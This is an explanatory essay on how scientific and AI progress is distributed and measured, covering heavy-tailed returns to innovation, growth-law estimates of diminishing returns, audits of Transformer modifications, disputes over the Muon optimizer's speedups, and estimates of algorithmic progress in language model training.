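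Others who study innovation doubt that a few large advances account for most progress. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) says that most progress in online business comes from hundreds or thousands of minor improvements. At Bing, where Kohavi's team ran the tests, dozens of changes each month together raised revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year.

A change that takes little work can have a large effect. In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested a different way to display ad headlines on Bing. The change took a few days to build and raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. It was worth as much as a year of ordinary improvements. By contrast, connecting Bing to social media cost more than $25 million and had a negligible effect.

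The economist Robin Hanson argued more broadly in a 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that research clearly shows most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. He wrote that computer science and AI had so far followed the same pattern. If so, no AI team is likely to get far ahead of the others by finding one big advance. He accepted some exceptions, including nuclear weapons.

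Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that played better than its predecessors without using anything people had learned about Go. Hanson replied that one large advance should change an estimate of the distribution of advances about as little as one large earthquake changes an estimate of the distribution of earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

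The strength of that reply depends on how surprising the advance was. Suppose a forecaster gives Yudkowsky's view a 20% chance, and an advance this large is three times more likely in a given period if that view is right than if it is wrong. One such advance raises the chance to 43%, and a second raises it to 69%. Even the first increase is substantial, so Hanson's answer works only if an advance like AlphaGo Zero was nearly as likely under his view as under Yudkowsky's.

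Yudkowsky also asked what evidence, short of catastrophe, would change Hanson's mind. Hanson proposed looking at citations. After adjusting for a field's average, citations follow nearly the same distribution in most disciplines, so if progress in machine learning were unusually uneven, its citations should be too. He acknowledged that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, but thought this unlikely. This flaw seems more serious than he allowed, because a paper cites an earlier advance once no matter how much it relied on that advance. A better test would measure how much each new method improved AI performance.

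Hanson's view can be consistent with the finding that a tenth of innovations capture half or more of the returns, because a tenth of 10,000 innovations is still 1,000. At the least concentrated end of Scherer and Harhoff's range, where the exponent is 1.47, the Pareto formula gives the top one in 10,000 about 5% of the total. At the most concentrated end, where the exponent is 1.03, it gives about 75%. Returns can therefore be very unequal without any single advance dominating, and whether one does depends on the part of the tail that researchers measure least well.

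One reader of Hanson's post objected that small advances can add up to a sudden jump. Many of the improvements behind the first nuclear bomb did not increase its explosive yield on their own, but together they raised it from zero to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT. The size of the jump matters more than the number of ideas behind it when judging whether one team could leap ahead.

Most technologies seem to develop more gradually than the bomb did. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) found that first versions usually have almost no practical value and then improve quickly. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a few dozen words and failed after three weeks. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years before the laser, and about every six months for more than 15 years afterwards.

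Korzekwa had not checked these patterns rigorously and thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one was mostly wrong. If first versions do tend to be poor, the two sides are partly arguing about how to divide credit. The laser became valuable through many later improvements, all of which depended on the first laser, so there is no single correct way to split its value between the original breakthrough and the improvements.

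### Picking winners in advance

Funders could avoid paying for so many failures if they could identify the large successes beforehand. Bing's managers failed to do this when they gave the headline idea a low priority. It went untested for more than six months, until an engineer noticed that testing it would take little work. Only about 10% to 20% of tests at Bing and Google have positive results. Some parts of Bing screen ideas before testing them on users, but Azevedo and colleagues found signs that this screening predicts the later results poorly.

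Experts have also had trouble predicting which larger inventions would succeed. According to Korzekwa, few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted it was suitable only for surface infections, but Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injected drug.

AI models might do better because they can read far more of the literature. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models, the newest being GPT-5.4, on 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. The events came from leading journals, widely read AI papers and benchmark leaderboards. For each model, the main results cover events after its training data ended.

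GPT-5.4 correctly chose which of four approaches would produce an advance 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49% on predicting whether an advance would happen at all, and no model scored above 53%. The fairer baseline for these scores is 50%, because they correct for a tendency to favour one answer, although always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by a median of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and more than two years for the older GPT-4o.

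The yes-or-no questions may have tested something narrower than foresight. Wu and colleagues created false claims by altering real findings. For example, researchers found that certain compounds strengthen the painkilling effect of opioids in mice without adding to some of their side effects. GPT-5.4's answer was no for this finding and yes for an altered version in which the painkilling effect did not increase. The model also scored only about 50% on events from before its training data ended, so the difficulty of predicting the future cannot fully explain its poor result on later events.

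People did better than GPT-4o in a smaller comparison on 100 AI events. With the same background material, they correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, against 52.5% for GPT-4o. They skipped events they recognised, but some may have partly remembered others. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models in the test, so we can't infer much about how people would do against the best ones.

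Other researchers report more success with easier targets. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) predicts which research concepts will become linked. Given one pair that later becomes linked and one that doesn't, its method ranks the first higher about 96% of the time. A method this good might still wrongly flag 10% of the pairs that never become linked while catching 90% of those that do. If only 1% of pairs become linked, 92% of its flags would be wrong.

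*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to predicting which ideas will succeed. It trained small models to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark, and they matched or beat much larger models. The work covers only language processing, and a better benchmark score does not establish lasting value. The CUSP events don't measure lasting value either, since Wu and colleagues asked whether and how results would appear, not which would prove most useful.

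Even modest skill at choosing projects can be valuable when returns are heavy-tailed. Suppose the value of projects is lognormal with a σ of 2, and a reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of that value. The 10% of projects with the highest scores will hold about 39% of the total value, nearly four times what a random tenth would hold. A funder who can afford only a few projects should use the scores to choose them. One who can test ideas cheaply should also try many that the reviewer ranked low, because the other 90% of projects still hold 61% of the value.

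## Why later breakthroughs tend to cost more or yield less

After a field has had a few large successes, the next one will often cost more or be less useful than the last. People call this diminishing returns, but they use the phrase for three different things, any of which can happen without the others.

### Three meanings of diminishing returns

Each new drug to prevent strokes may need more research than the one before. For example, a company that tested 1,000 compounds to find its first drug might have to test 5,000 to find its second.

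Each new drug may also add less benefit. Suppose three drugs each prevent 40% of the strokes that would otherwise occur, and doctors add them one at a time. In a group of patients who would have had 100 strokes, the first drug prevents 40, the second 24 and the third about 14. The third drug cuts risk by the same proportion as the first, but fewer strokes remain to be prevented. Gains from new AI training methods can overlap similarly.

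A drug's average benefit per patient usually shrinks as doctors extend its use. A drug that cuts the risk of stroke by 40% prevents 8 strokes among 100 patients with a 20% risk, but less than one among 100 patients with a 2% risk. Doctors usually treat the patients at highest risk first, so later prescriptions do less good even if research hasn't become harder.

Progress per researcher can fall for any of these reasons, and each implies a different forecast. If discoveries take more effort, progress will slow unless budgets grow. If each discovery adds less benefit, the forecast depends on how much of the problem remains. If one discovery has already reached most of the people it can help, further progress depends on finding another.

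### The standard growth law

Economists usually describe rising effort with one equation:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the stock of useful knowledge. Researchers measure it indirectly, for instance by output per worker, and its growth rate is its proportional increase per year.
- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- θ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
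- λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.75, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work, doubling the effort raises growth by 68%.
- β (beta) sets how much harder growth becomes as knowledge accumulates. If β is 2, a doubling of A cuts the growth rate from the same effort to a quarter.

The economist Paul Romer's 1990 model corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 0, so a permanent rise in the number of researchers permanently raises growth. The American economy has instead grown by an average of 2% a year for two centuries, despite large increases in research spending (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, 2026). In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a positive β to explain this.

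To find the steady growth rate, take logarithms of both sides:

ln(growth rate) = ln θ + λ ln L − β ln A

Let g be the growth rate of A and n the growth rate of L. As time passes, the term λ ln L rises by λn a year and β ln A rises by βg. If growth is steady, the left side does not change, so λn − βg = 0 and

g = (λ/β) × n

Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, reach the same result with φ in place of 1 − β.

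Suppose λ is 0.75, β is 2 and research effort grows by 4% a year. Knowledge then grows at a steady rate of (λ/β) × 4%, or 1.5% a year. If a government doubles research effort once and then lets it grow at 4% as before, knowledge growth jumps to about 2.5% and drifts back to 1.5%. Knowledge ends up permanently about 30% higher than it would have been (2^(λ/β) ≈ 1.3).

If effort stops growing, progress slows but does not stop. The growth rate after t years is g/(1 + βgt), where g is the initial rate, so it halves after 1/(βg) years, or 33 years in this example. All of this assumes that effort grows for reasons unrelated to A, which may no longer hold when AI does the research.

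### Chips, crops and medicines

The best-known evidence comes from a 2020 paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares research effort with the growth it produced in several industries and in the economy as a whole. Keeping up the usual doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Diminishing returns were less severe than this suggests, because chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the 43 years Bloom and colleagues studied. The number of researchers grew by about 6.7% a year and density by about 35%, so if λ is 1, β is only 0.19. Each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the last. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3, so research effort must rise eightfold to keep growth steady each time productivity doubles.

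Yields of major crops such as corn and soybeans kept rising at a fairly steady pace while research on them grew much faster. Measured by years of life saved relative to the amount of research on the disease, cancer research became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards. Ideas in a field may therefore get easier to find for a while before they get harder.

Newer data show the same overall pattern. Fort and colleagues used census records through 2021 and found that research inputs had tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. A 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar decline.

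Productivity in drug research is usually measured in approvals per dollar. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. They named the trend Eroom's law by spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip density.

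Harder science is only one possible cause of the 80-fold fall in drug approvals per dollar. Regulators came to demand larger trials, and a new drug must compete with all the older ones, many of them now cheap. Counting approvals gives a minor variation on an existing drug the same weight as a cure. Since a few drugs probably provide much of the total benefit, the benefit per dollar could have fallen by much less than approvals did, or by more.

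In 2020 Scannell and other researchers reported that drug approvals per dollar had stopped falling around 2010 and had then risen somewhat. They thought that better genetic evidence for choosing targets and a shift toward rare diseases had helped. If the earlier decline had continued, approvals per dollar would have fallen by almost half between 2010 and 2018.

### Has the supply of ideas slowed?

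Bloom and colleagues divide growth by research effort, which combines two steps:

growth / research = (ideas / research) × (growth / ideas)

Fort and colleagues tried to measure the steps separately. They used patents as a stand-in for ideas and linked them to census records covering all American firms with employees. Patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. The decline that earlier researchers saw does appear among publicly traded companies, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. Even among them, citations and "breakthrough" patents (those that differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones) rose relative to spending.

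They also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending tended to get about 20% more patents. By the 2010s, it got about 39% more. On these figures, research within a firm still has diminishing returns, since doubling the spending doesn't double the patents, but the returns have improved.

The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. Growth from other sources declined instead. Between 2007 and 2012, sales at patenting firms fell by about 6%. New patents predicted a gain of 2 points, while job cuts and other factors predicted a loss of 8. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, though they did not measure this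 directly. The general argument, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk puts it, is that ideas might just be harder to sell.

Patents measure ideas imperfectly, because firms leave many discoveries unpatented and the rules for granting patents change. But if patents had merely become easier to get, their link to growth should have weakened. A more serious problem is that a patent can raise one firm's sales by taking customers from another, which adds little to the economy.

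*The rising returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) presents evidence that the return on an extra dollar of research rose sharply in American manufacturing, but that rivals' research also became more effective, so innovations went out of date sooner. An invention that earns $10 million a year brings in $100 million if it lasts ten years, but only half that if it lasts five. Firms could therefore find ideas as easily as ever and still have to spend more to stay ahead.

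Bloom's measure is more useful for predicting how much a research budget will add to the economy, because growth per unit of research fell whatever the cause. The evidence from Fort and colleagues is more relevant to predicting the number of inventions, and it gives little reason to expect a decline.

### Who does the research

A count of researchers can overstate how much research effort has grown. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, and if the people best suited to research were already doing it, the newcomers lowered the average ability. In a 2024 draft, Ekerdt and Wu estimated that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

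One estimate of researchers' ability is based on their pay. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work are less productive than the average researcher. The estimate is reliable only if pay reflects research ability and the spread of underlying ability among workers has stayed the same since 1960.

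A 49% fall in researchers' average ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. In an example where the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, knowledge grows by 1.5% and λ is 1, measuring research effort by headcount gives a β of 2. Correcting for the fall in ability reduces the growth of effort to 1.8% a year and β to 1.2. The fall in ability should end when the share of people in research stops rising. If effort then grows only as fast as the population, at 1% a year, the law predicts long-run growth of 0.8% a year with the correction and 0.5% without it. Ekerdt and Wu's correction, which uses real data, makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high as it would be without the correction.

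Patent data offer some support. In 2026, Ekerdt and Wu reported that inventors who first patented in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of each patent. They caution that the later inventors may have been less experienced or had more to learn before they could contribute.

Another explanation is "fishing out", in which each idea found leaves fewer to find, so the same team finds fewer as knowledge grows. Klüppel and Knott (2022) tested this on American firms in *Are ideas being fished out?* and found that firms instead produce more new knowledge when the existing stock is larger.

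Their finding is compatible with slowing growth. New knowledge each year equals the growth rate times A, so under the law it is proportional to A^(1−β). Fishing out therefore requires a β above 1. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the stock doubles each researcher's output of new knowledge but halves the growth rate, because that output is a smaller share of the larger stock.

A β of 3 is harder to reconcile with their result. Klüppel and Knott also found that research productivity kept falling after they allowed for knowledge and labour, so something else must be contributing to the decline. An estimate of β from economy-wide data probably reflects changes in the workforce, competition and regulation as well as the difficulty of discovery. Fort and colleagues add that economists can make the law fit any industry or period by choosing a different β for each. Forecasters should be wary of applying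 a β from one field to another.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

Economic growth is an indirect measure of scientific progress, so Park and two co-authors tried to measure progress from citations. They reported in 2023 that scientific papers had become much less "disruptive". A paper's score on their index is the average over all later papers that cite it or any of its references. A later paper counts as 1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites the paper and at least one of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references.

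The disruption index is based on the idea that a disruptive paper makes earlier work less relevant, so later researchers stop citing that work. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 30 cite both it and its references, and 10 cite only the references, the index is (60 − 30)/100, or 0.3. The average index for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor note the common criticism that changes in citation habits could have produced the decline. For example, reference lists have grown longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite both a given paper and one of that paper's own references. The index also fails to count some obvious advances as disruptive, including AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

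Holst and colleagues raised a more damaging objection in 2024. A paper with no references in the database scores 1 if anyone cites it, because no later paper can cite it along with its references. Older papers are more likely to lack references, often because the database is incomplete. If 20% of old papers and 2% of new ones lacked references, and all other papers averaged zero, the average score would fall by 90% without any change in science. Holst and colleagues found that most of the reported decline disappeared when they removed these papers. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after they adjust for the problem.

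The size of the decline is therefore unreliable, and a forecaster should give it little weight. Even in the original figures, the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew enormously. That would mean that each breakthrough took more papers, but that breakthroughs were as frequent as before.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a survey that doesn't rely on citations. In it, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. Science had many more people and much more money by the 1980s, so this also suggests that effort per major discovery rose. However, scientists may find it easier to recognise the importance of older work, because its effects have had longer to become clear.

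Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the volume of papers is part of the problem. Researchers can read only so much, so they concentrate on work that is already famous and miss unusual ideas. In the growth law this would lower λ, because extra research would make other research less productive. Adding researchers would then help less than a forecaster might expect, even in a field with plenty left to discover.

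### Why returns can recover

A new tool can reverse diminishing returns. It may raise θ, so the same researchers get more done, or open a field where nobody has yet found the easy results. Narayanan and Kapoor compare working in a new field to picking fruit from new trees, and give genetics, molecular biology and computer science as examples of fields that opened in the past century. They think the shortage of easy discoveries can at best partly explain slowdowns within a field. The laser, for example, greatly sped up progress in making artificial light brighter.

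Breakthroughs can move from one industry to another. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, according to Fort and colleagues, while the share from firms in information, management and professional services reached 66%. A study of manufacturers alone would therefore miss most breakthrough patents from the 2010s.

Growth per unit of research fell across the whole economy, even though the figures include computing, genetics and every other field that opened during the period. New fields apparently didn't appear often enough, or bring large enough gains, to offset the decline from all its causes.

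Moving to a new line of work can still be the best choice for a single team. Suppose a line of work yields 10 units of progress in its first year and 20% less each year after that. It will yield 50 units in total, but only about 5 of them will come after the tenth year. If, at that point, a new idea takes the same resources to pursue and has a one-in-five chance of opening a similar line, it is worth 10 units on average, about twice as much as staying.

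### Telling a maturing line of work from a new one

If a field has a long record, a forecaster can estimate its β. With λ equal to 1, the formula is

β = ln(factor by which growth per unit of effort fell) / ln(factor by which A rose)

Suppose a battery's capacity has doubled while its percentage growth per researcher has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. Then β is ln 4 / ln 2, or 2, and keeping the same pace through the next doubling will take four times as many researchers. The estimate needs data from several points in time, because one unusually good or bad year can change it a lot.

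The choice of scale can make steady progress look like a slowdown. If a medical test improves from 80% accuracy to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%, each gain is half the previous one, but every step also halves the number of errors. Whether progress has slowed depends on whether users care about the number of correct results or mistakes.

A new line of work has too short a record for the formula, so a forecaster has to look at who is making progress and how. Fort and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Jones showing that inventors' age at their first invention and the size of their teams both rise as knowledge grows. If small teams of newcomers still set records, the field is therefore probably young. If almost every gain takes a large team, expensive equipment and careful adjustment of a familiar method, it is probably mature. A new tool that quickly solves several problems on which older methods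 had stalled is also a good sign, since a single success could be luck.

Fast-growing budgets can hide a field's maturity by keeping progress steady, as they did in chips. In the growth law, progress is steady when βg equals λn. If effort then stops growing, the pace halves after 1/(λn) years, so a forecast doesn't require β. If λ is 1 and research effort has been growing by 20% a year, the pace will halve within about five years of budgets levelling off. If effort has been growing by 4% a year, it will take 25 years.

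Experts have often declared a field finished too early. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of physics in the 1890s, just before relativity and quantum theory. A forecaster can allow for this by separately estimating the chance that the current line of research keeps slowing and the chance that a new one opens. If a new line has a 5% chance of opening each year, the chance over ten years is about 40%, which is too high to ignore even though continued slowing is more likely.

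## Judging a claimed advance in how AI models are trained

The replication projects in psychology and medicine don't show how often new ways of training AI models replicate. Two audits of proposed changes to the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, come closer to measuring that rate. In each audit, one team trained the same model with and without each change and compared the results.

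### Two audits of the Transformer

By 2021 researchers had published dozens of modifications to the Transformer, but developers mostly kept using something close to the original. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase at Google for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Their baseline had 223 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. They kept the training settings fixed, trained nearly every version on the same web text, and tested those versions on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation.

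Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were usually minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the team's own codebase. The success of changes from that codebase suggests that a gain can depend on software details that the paper leaves out.

To check whether they had built the modifications correctly, Narang and colleagues asked the creators of 12 methods to review the code. Six replied, and all said it was correct. Each method might also have needed its own settings, so the team tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the 2.182 the ordinary Transformer had reached after the same amount of training. Other methods might have benefited more from tuning.

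In May 2026, a team at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, by Zhao, Lu and colleagues, reports tests of 19 modifications; its stated total of 20 includes the unmodified baseline. The team chose the 19 to cover the main parts of the design, not at random.

Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with the same data and settings. Each model's score was its average accuracy on 12 standard tests. To measure noise, the team trained the baseline three times from different random starting points, which gave scores of 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. The standard deviation was 0.21 percentage points, so a gain of less than about half a point could easily be luck.

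| Result at 1.2 billion parameters | Modifications | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| More than two standard deviations better | 6 | 2 |
| Within two standard deviations | 7 | 0 |
| More than two standard deviations worse | 6 | 5 |

The correction accounts for the number of methods tested. Without it, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of 19 worthless methods appeared to work. Two improvements held up after the correction. Softpick, which lets the model ignore some earlier words completely, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which changes where the model rescales its internal signals, gained 0.7.

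The team then trained the baseline and 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts, less than a tenth of the way through training. Two other methods, both of which had lowered the score at the smaller size, broke down too. Softpick was therefore the only one of the 19 that passed the corrected test and also trained successfully at the larger size.

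The share of methods that help at all is probably higher than one in 19. All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of them had scored within the noise of the baseline at 1.2 billion. The team trained the larger baseline only once, so an unluckily low score would make all seven look better. But if the noise was similar at both sizes, luck alone would be unlikely to explain even the smallest gain. The corrected test also required a single run to gain about 0.6 points, so a method with a true gain of 0.5 would pass less than a third of the time.

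The evidence for Softpick is weaker than its P value of 0.005 suggests. Zhao and colleagues got that value by comparing three runs of Softpick with the three baseline runs, and they argue that it needs no correction because the test concerns a single method. However, they had picked Softpick for extra runs because it was the strongest of its type, and a correction that multiplies the P value by 19 raises it to 0.10.

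The team did not tune the settings for each method, because that would have made it harder to tell a better method from better tuning. They also simplified some methods. For example, their version of HyperConnections lacked part of the original design. Its creators had reported benefits from the original in a much larger model. A failure in this audit therefore means the method did not help under one shared recipe at these sizes.

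The baseline already included earlier methods that had worked. Two of them, SwiGLU and RMSNorm, were among the minor changes that had helped in the 2021 audit. New methods had to improve on everything developers had kept, so a low pass rate is compatible with a long record of progress.

The audit also shows why the choice of measure matters. Sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered test accuracy by 16 points. Judged by loss alone, the method would have seemed to fall only slightly short.

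### The dispute over faster optimizers

Many of the boldest claims about training costs concern optimizers. AdamW has been the standard choice for years, and papers on alternatives commonly report training a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The savings would be large because pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, has been the most expensive part of building a model.

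*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025, found much smaller gains. It compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, searching for good settings for each optimizer separately. It then estimated how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss as each alternative. If an alternative needs 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

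Much of the reported advantage over AdamW came from comparisons with a poorly tuned version of it. Several papers had run AdamW with settings borrowed from GPT-3, an older and much larger language model. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing one of those settings, the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step), made AdamW up to twice as fast. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

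The best rivals to AdamW were optimizers that treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately, of which Muon is the best known. Their advantage over AdamW shrank from a factor of as much as 1.4 in the smallest models to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where Wen and colleagues found no improvement in average test accuracy. They predicted by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

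In December 2025, Qiu, Chen and colleagues reported in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the gains need not shrink as models grow. Muon and two similar optimizers kept a steady speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the settings on the smallest model and used rules to adjust them for larger ones. When they instead adjusted Muon's settings with a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times.

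Small errors in the settings matter because loss falls slowly as computing power rises. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power, then the computing power needed to reach a given loss L is proportional to L^(−20). Reducing loss by 2% therefore takes nearly 50% more computing power, so an optimizer with slightly wrong settings can lose its whole advantage.

The reply has the stronger evidence on this point. Qiu and colleagues doubled and halved the settings of all four optimizers in the larger models and found no improvement. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest model from smaller models, and they describe checking the predictions with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's predicted settings may have been worse.

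The two groups also trained on different amounts of data. The 1.1 figure comes from a model trained on eight times the usual amount for its size, whereas the group that replied used roughly the usual amount. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that with enough pretraining data, AdamW does better than Muon after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The reversal came at a lower ratio of data to parameters in larger models. A steady advantage in pretraining loss might therefore disappear once the model is fine-tuned for use.

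The result can also depend on whether training methods are compared by data or by training time. In the small experiments of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every main comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when the researchers measured training time. In the version of Muon they used, the optimizer's own calculations took more than half of that time. Better software can make these calculations faster. Large training runs may also favour Muon, because *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that it handles large batches of data per step better than AdamW, and large batches make it easier to spread the work over many chips.

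*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon, and the developers of Kimi K2, another large Chinese model, used a variant. Adoption by several competing companies is good evidence that Muon works at scale, but it doesn't show how much computing power they saved. For models of about a billion parameters, the controlled comparisons support a speedup of 1.1 to 1.4 times, well short of 2.

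### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can compare an optimizer with a new network design by measuring each one's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the computing power needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 50, the gain is 2. The gain can vary with the amount of computing power, so it is written as a function f(C), where the new method with computing power C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with C.

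The gain depends on C because some methods help more in larger training runs. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a × C^(−p) with the old method and as b × C^(−q) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p equals q, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's loss falls faster, so that q is larger than p, the gain grows with computing power. If p/q is 0.75, for example, a run 10,000 times as large has ten times the gain.

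In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used this framework to investigate an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods had made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed or replaced individual improvements in small models and measured the effect of each. Most made training less than twice as efficient.

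The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements gained only a factor of 7.9 over an LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced. Overlap is common when two changes address the same problem. For example, if two methods can each keep training stable, a developer who already uses one gets little from adding the other.

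The team could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models, even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested. They found most of the rest by extrapolating to the much larger training runs of 2023. At that scale, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and that a better balance between model size and data (Chinchilla scaling) gave a 3.7-fold gain.

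The reconstructed total was 3,360. Because gains multiply, the team measured each change's share in logarithms, and the two changes together account for

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 88%

This resembles the heavy tails found among inventions.

The 88% figure is based on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that the team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. Over that range, an error of 0.05 in the exponent of f(C) would change the gain by a factor of 1.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a total of 6,930 from the same research, about twice the latest figure. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the logarithmic gain when the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. The conclusion that a few changes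 dominate is therefore more secure than the total, although better-tuned LSTMs could weaken it too.

If an algorithm's gains grow with scale, measured progress can continue without new ideas. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then only build larger ones, and the advantage over LSTMs is ten times as large by 2025. A statistical study could record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even though the algorithms had not changed.

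The gain credited to a training advance depends on which earlier method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger modern Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who wants to know whether a company will improve on its current method should use that method for the comparison.

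### How fast training methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress, the improvement in AI that comes from better methods rather than more computing power, range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year. Ho and colleagues put it at about 3-fold for pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study.

The highest estimates come from more recent models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing level of performance fell between 2023 and 2025. For each level, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with less computing power than any before them. The median line implies a 16-fold improvement a year, and a weighted average implies about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, the author expected a 20-fold improvement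 over the following year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2-fold and 200-fold.

With so few models, comparing one pair can produce an absurd estimate of progress. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computing power. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of more than 200 million (5¹²) in a year. Developers also differ in skill, so a more efficient model may come from a better team instead of a new discovery. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach the same capability, while advances shared by all developers improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.5 over the period studied.

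Matching an existing model is also easier than surpassing the best one. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the parent, which had to be built first. A high catch-up rate is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the best models improve.

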